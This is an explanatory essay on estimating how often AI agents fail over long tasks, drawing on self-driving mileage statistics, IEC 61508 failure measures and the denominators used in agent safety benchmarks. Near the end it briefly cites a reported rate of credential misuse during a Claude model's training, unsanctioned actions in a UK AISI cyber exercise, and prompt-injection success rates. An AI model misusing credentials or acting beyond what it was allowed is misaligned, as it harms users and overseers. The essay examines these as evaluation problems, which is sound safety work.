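*Measuring the Unmeasurable* presents its fitted Markov chains partly as a way to answer questions about longer trajectories without testing the agent again. In its opening example, a financial company's refund agent completes 72% of the tasks in a customer-service benchmark, and the company wants to know how often it would succeed with a larger step budget. Once the chain has passed both of its tests, its transition probabilities give the chance of success within any number of steps.

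*Measuring the Unmeasurable* pools transitions from early and late steps. Its test of success times can detect a change in the transition probabilities, but only over the lengths the logs cover. A chain fitted to 50-step logs can therefore pass both of the paper's tests and still be wrong about step 120. To support a claim about 500 steps, a developer needs logs that reach 500 steps, and could then count the failures in them. The chain is still useful for interpolation, such as estimating the failure rate at 300 steps from trajectories of many lengths.

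The smoothing also forces the hazard among unfinished trajectories to settle at a constant above zero, because it gives every state some chance of failing and some chance of leading to every other state. A chain of this kind can't reproduce the agent in the first row of the table above, whose hazard falls towards zero. The choice of model matters even when two models fit about equally well, as Ord found with the curves for METR's data.

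### Miles without a crash

Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem, with the mile as the step. Kalra and Paddock (*Driving to Safety*, 2016) calculated how far cars would have to drive to show they are as safe as human drivers. They assumed a constant failure rate per mile and used the same zero-failure bound as above. American traffic had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

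If failures do occur, more driving is needed. Estimating a fatality rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are common enough that a few million miles of testing would be sufficient. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety against fatal accidents by test driving alone.

The calculation treats all miles as interchangeable, just as 1−(1−p)ⁿ treats steps. The website Driverless Future objects that developers can collect miles fastest on highways, which are also the safest roads. About a quarter of American miles in 2015 were on interstates, but only about 12% of fatal accidents were. A car exactly as dangerous as human drivers on every kind of road would therefore have about a 24% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death if it were tested only on interstates, instead of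 the intended 5%. The site suggests counting hours or intersections instead. It also points out that the failure rate changes whenever the developer updates the software, so miles driven before an update may be poor evidence of how safe the car is afterward.

Its most prominent complaint is that Kalra and Paddock ignore the correlation between kinds of accident. A car that has few minor crashes probably has few fatal ones too, so the site would use minor crashes as evidence about fatal ones. This would shorten the tests a great deal, but it relies on an assumption about how the two rates are related. For agents, the link between mistyped commands and leaked customer data is much less obvious.

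Salako and Zhao apply their model of correlated trials to miles, because a sudden change in driving conditions can cause several mistakes in a row. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use a smaller unit, a safety monitor's single decision to let the car proceed or to intervene. They call independence between successive decisions "only approximate, at best". One of their illustrations uses a log of 50,000 decisions with four failures. If the monitor decided ten times a second, the log would cover 83 minutes of driving, and neighbouring decisions would concern almost the same scene.

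Salako and Muhammad also show that a log that omits the type of each failure, such as a false alarm or a missed danger, can lead even an assessor who tries to be cautious to dangerously optimistic conclusions. An agent log that records only the total numbers of steps and failures is similarly flawed, because it doesn't show whether the hazard rises over a trajectory.

Other researchers question the assumption that the assessor knows nothing about the car except its mileage. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) finds that prior knowledge can help substantially if the car's design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing. One of those researchers defended the approach in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to an engineering mailing list, arguing that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first. But the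 researcher conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

A developer can instead make a smaller claim at each stage. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer deploys cars in stages and uses the safe operation so far to bound the chance of failure over a limited future period. A developer of agents could extend trajectories in the same way, from 50 steps to 100 and then 200, with closer supervision at each new length. The first trajectories at a new length still carry an untested risk, but few of them run before the developer has evidence about it.

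### Failures per demand and per hour

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has separate scales for two kinds of use. An emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant acts only when something goes wrong, so the standard limits its dangerous failures per demand. For a function that works constantly, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that a fault in a rarely used function can stay hidden and does no harm until someone needs the function. With frequent use, a fault can lead directly to an accident, so the important measure is how often faults occur. According to Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, the dividing line is one demand a year, with a further condition on how often engineers test the function.

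*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces the limits for the standard's four safety levels. The two ends of the scale are:

| Safety level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least strict) | below 1 in 10 | below 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 (strictest) | below 1 in 10,000 | below 1 in 100 million |

At each level, the limit per demand is numerically 10,000 times the limit per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the two limits roughly agree for a function needed once a year. If a function is needed every hour, failing on one in ten demands would mean an average of one dangerous failure every ten hours, a rate 10,000 times the hourly limit for the lowest level. So converting a rate per demand into a rate per hour requires the number of demands per hour, just as converting a rate per trajectory into a rate per deployment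 requires the number of trajectories.

The standard also allows no claim stricter than one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands or in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing even the level 4 rate per hour through failure-free operation would take about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years.

An agent that starts every task afresh resembles a function that acts on demand, with each trajectory as one demand. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* treats the failure probability per demand as constant on the condition that demands are far enough apart for the software to restart between them. Restarting the software corresponds to starting a new session for an agent. An agent that works for weeks with the same memory and accounts is closer to a function that works constantly, and a failure rate per trajectory is of little use for it because it has only one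 trajectory.

The border between the two kinds is not sharp. A white paper from NTNU, a Norwegian university, notes that IEC 61511, a related standard for the process industry, permits either measure for functions that are needed more than once a year but not constantly. An assessor who chooses the measure after seeing the data could pick the more flattering one.

### Which unit do published figures for agents use?

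Published figures for agents are mostly per trajectory. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks from agents that work with a user's files and tools, reports three safety rates as shares of runs, each with a different denominator. One divides by all scheduled runs, another by all conclusive runs, and the third only by runs that ended in certain safety states. If 100 of 1,000 scheduled runs went wrong and 400 ended in those states, the rate would be 10% with the first denominator and 25% with the third. Anyone reporting a per-trajectory rate therefore also needs to specify which trajectories count.

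*AgentS4D* handles the dependence between its runs well. It draws its cases from 76 source tasks and computes uncertainty intervals by resampling whole tasks, along with everything derived from them.

Anthropic's figure for credential misuse during the training of Claude Mythos 5.1 is also a share of trajectories. A reader can't use such a figure to estimate the rate on longer tasks without knowing how long the trajectories were and when the misuse occurred in them. A reader can calculate two rates from the UK AI Security Institute's account of its cybersecurity exercise, because it gives both the number of unsanctioned actions and the number of trajectories that contained them.

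A claim about a whole deployment also requires converting the risk per trajectory into a risk across all trajectories. The developer in the first section wanted a chance below 10% of any forbidden action in 100,000 trajectories. Summing the risk over those trajectories gives a required failure rate below one in a million per trajectory, and showing this would take about three million test trajectories without a failure. A test of 299 trajectories without a failure supports a claim that the rate is below 1%, which would still allow about 1,000 failing trajectories in that deployment.

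The prompt injection tests described earlier report the attacker's success rate after several numbers of attempts, which is a better format than a single rate. A developer could likewise publish an agent's failure rate at 50, 150 and 500 steps, along with the number of trajectories that reached each length.
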